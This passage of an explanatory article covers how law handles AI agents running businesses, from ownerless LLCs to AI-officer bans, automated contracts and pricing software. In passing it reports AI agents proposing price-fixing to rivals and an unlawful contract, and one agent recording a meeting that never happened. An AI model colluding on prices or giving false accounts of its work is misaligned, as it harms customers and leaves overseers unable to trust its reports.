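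Signing ten leases at a time limits this danger only if the board learns how one batch of stores is doing before the next batch is signed. It may take three years to tell whether a store has succeeded, so the directors need an earlier measure, such as sales after six months, and should decide beforehand what result would halt the next batch. They also need at least one employee who can choose sites without the agent, because the right to switch it off is of little use if nobody can take over its work.

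### A company with no human members

All of this assumes that people own the company and sit on its board. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that American law may not require either. His argument relies on the limited liability company, or LLC, a type of firm whose owners are called members. An LLC needs no board. A contract called the operating agreement sets out how the LLC makes decisions, and the law allows it to contain almost any terms.

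In Bayern's scheme, a founder first creates an LLC with herself as the only member. She writes an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a certain program decides, and she gives the company some money. She then resigns, which leaves the company with no members. Its agreement remains in force, and it can still own property, sign contracts and sue. The program has no legal rights of its own, but in practice it can buy a shop, because the company must carry out its decisions.

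Critics object that such a company would not last long enough to do much. Under the uniform LLC act, on which many states base their laws, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern replies that the operating agreement can change this default. He also suggests that two LLCs could own each other, so that each has a member. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who has written against the idea, doubts that judges would read these laws so literally. The 90-day period seems to exist so that heirs can take over when a sole owner dies, and a court could reasonably refuse to use it to create a company without people.

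Banks are a more immediate obstacle. They must generally identify the people who control a company before opening an account for it, and an ownerless company would have nobody to name. The company would also need people to host the program and receive legal papers.

Another legal scholar, Lynn LoPucki, thinks Bayern's method could work and is dangerous. He argues that criminals could use such companies, and that punishment has little effect on a company with no owners to lose money or go to prison. He doubts that states would stop it, because they compete for company registration fees. No court seems to have tested either scholar's argument.

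The businesses run by Claudius, Luna and Steve don't depend on the answer. Each has human owners who want the profits, which they would have to give up if they followed Bayern's steps. His argument matters more to someone who wants a business to run with nobody answerable for it.

### Bills to keep AI out of office

Some American legislators want to rule out AI executives explicitly. Ohio's House Bill 469, which Representative Thad Claggett introduced in 2025, would declare AI systems nonsentient and deny them legal personhood. The bill would also prevent them from being recognised as officers, directors or managers, according to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission. Claggett told News From The States that courts must be able to say "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind".

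The House's technology committee held hearings on the bill in October and November 2025. By April 2026 it had not sent the bill to the full chamber, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469*. It will lapse if legislators don't pass it before their two-year session closes at the end of 2026. The Missouri House of Representatives has considered a similar "AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act", which would bar AI from the same positions in any corporation, partnership or other legal entity.

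*Married to the Wrong Idea*, published by the Consumer Choice Center, an advocacy group, argues that the Ohio bill would discourage start-ups and interfere with smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement automatically. The risk depends on how courts read the bill. A program that decides how an online fund invests its money might count as a manager, but one that releases a payment on a fixed date hardly would.

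A bigger weakness is that these bills regulate titles. Skyfall could no longer appoint Steve as chief executive of an Ohio company, but it could give the title to an employee and let Steve make the same decisions. Bayern's company might also fall outside the bills, since its agreement only promises to follow the program's instructions and need not name it as manager. Idaho and Utah have already passed laws against legal personhood for AI, but his scheme also avoids those laws, because the company is the legal person.

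### Where employment law reaches further

Other laws apply to the software's decisions, whoever is formally the director. The European Union's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are intended for hiring, promotion, dismissal, evaluating workers or assigning tasks according to workers' behaviour. Companies that use such systems will have to assign competent people to oversee them, keep records and inform the workers. The act specifically requires overseers to understand automation bias. After a change in July 2026, these duties will apply from 2 December 2027. The duties for AI built into regulated products such as machinery will apply from 2 August 2028.

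Deciding which products to sell or how many napkins to order isn't on the high-risk list. Mona could therefore keep ordering for the Stockholm café with few new obligations, but the high-risk rules would apply when Mona hires baristas. EU data protection law already gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to purely automated decisions that seriously affect them.

A California law of September 2026 bans employers from letting AI alone decide to dismiss someone. The San Francisco dismissal came a month earlier, but the ban probably wouldn't have covered it anyway, because people at Andon Labs reviewed Luna's recommendation before carrying it out. It is less clear whether the ban covers an employer who reads a recommendation for 45 seconds and agrees. If that counts as a human decision, the ban will change very little. An employer who wants to be safe should have someone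 look at the attendance records and hear the employee's side before seeing what the software recommends.

### Contracts nobody read

A company usually can't escape a contract because software made it. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, automated systems can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about a discount for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

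Approval limits are therefore weaker against outsiders than they look. If a company tells its agent not to spend more than $80 but lets it send binding orders for $800, a supplier who knew nothing of the limit has a good case for payment. The company should block the larger order in the payment system or tell suppliers what the agent may agree to. (An unlawful bargain, like the onion contract that Anthropic's office-shop agents proposed, is a different matter, because courts generally refuse to enforce those.)

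The law on mistaken contracts is harder to apply when no human considered the deal. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault on a Singapore cryptocurrency exchange led programs to trade at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades, and B2C2, which had profited, sued. A party can sometimes cancel a contract if the other side knew it was a mistake. Because only computers had been trading, Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what B2C2's programmer had known when he wrote the program. It found that he hadn't set out to exploit such an error, and held that the exchange was wrong to reverse the trades. This test suits a fixed program better than a language model, because nobody who built the model had the deal in mind, and the model may have written "this must be a mistake" just before it accepted.

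### Prices that software coordinates

Competition law forbids competitors to agree on prices, and using software is no defence. In 2015 David Topkins, an American poster seller, pleaded guilty to fixing prices on Amazon after he and his competitors agreed to coordinate them using pricing algorithms. If a shop's AI agent wrote to the shop's rivals and proposed $2.50 for drinks, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in the Vending-Bench simulation, a court would very likely treat the messages as the shop's own. Companies are already liable for cartels that their sales staff form against the directors' instructions.

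An agreement on prices becomes difficult to prove when the agents never write to each other. Suppose two shops buy a drink for $1 and sell it for $2. One shop's agent raises its price to $2.50, and the other sees this and does the same. Customers then pay 50 cents more, just as they would if the shops had agreed to the increase. American law generally allows this kind of parallel pricing, since each shop has merely reacted to a public price. Agents can react within seconds and without impatience, so they may keep prices high more reliably than people would.

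If rivals give confidential sales figures to the same supplier of pricing software, and the software uses them to recommend prices to all of them, authorities may argue that the companies have coordinated through the supplier. The US government made that argument in its 2024 lawsuit against RealPage, whose software recommends apartment rents. A retailer should know what data its pricing agent receives about competitors. It should also keep the agent's messages, partly because they may be the only evidence that the retailer set its prices independently.

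### When nobody understood the decision

Those who think existing duties are enough can point out that directors have always relied on work they couldn't do themselves. For a warehouse roof, a retailer's board hires a competent engineer, asks sensible questions and acts on warnings. Courts judge the directors by how they chose and supervised the engineer, and can judge them the same way when they use an AI agent. On this view, the board need not know why the agent picked a particular site, as long as it knows how often the agent's earlier choices succeeded and what the company could lose if this one fails.

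This argument is persuasive up to a point, and it avoids holding software to a standard that people don't meet, since human managers often can't explain a hunch either. But an engineer can lose their licence, and can explain the calculations if the roof leaks. A language model can also produce an explanation on request, but the explanation may not describe what led to the choice. Claudius's notes about a meeting with security that never happened give reason to suspect this.

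The more serious gap is that shareholders may have no one to recover from after an agent has opened 50 bad stores, even if a court would agree that the board should have asked more questions. Directors breach Delaware's monitoring duty only if they act in bad faith, for example by ignoring a warning they saw. Directors who sincerely trusted a system that nobody understood were only careless. Delaware's Supreme Court held directors liable for carelessness in 1985, after they approved the sale of the company Trans Union in a two-hour meeting with hardly any documents. The state legislature responded the next year by letting companies adopt the clauses that spare careless directors from paying damages.

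The same shareholders would usually recover nothing if a human executive had made that mistake. Most of this gap therefore predates AI, and companies accept it because directors who feared paying for every failure would take too few risks. But AI can extend it to more decisions. When a human executive chooses badly, the board can at least dismiss him, and other executives notice. When an AI agent chooses badly, the manager who supervised it can say he followed the procedure, the supplier can say the customer set the goal, and nobody's prospects suffer.

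Outsiders are in a better position than shareholders, because the company has to honour its contracts and pay its fines whoever made the decision. They lose that protection if the company can't pay. For example, an AI agent could run a company with $5,000 in the bank and promise refunds of $50 each to 400 customers. The company would owe $20,000 and could pay only a quarter of it. Directors' duties would do little for those customers, because directors owe these duties mainly to the company. Requiring such a business to hold a deposit or insurance in proportion to the orders it accepts would help customers more than a rule about who may sit on its board.
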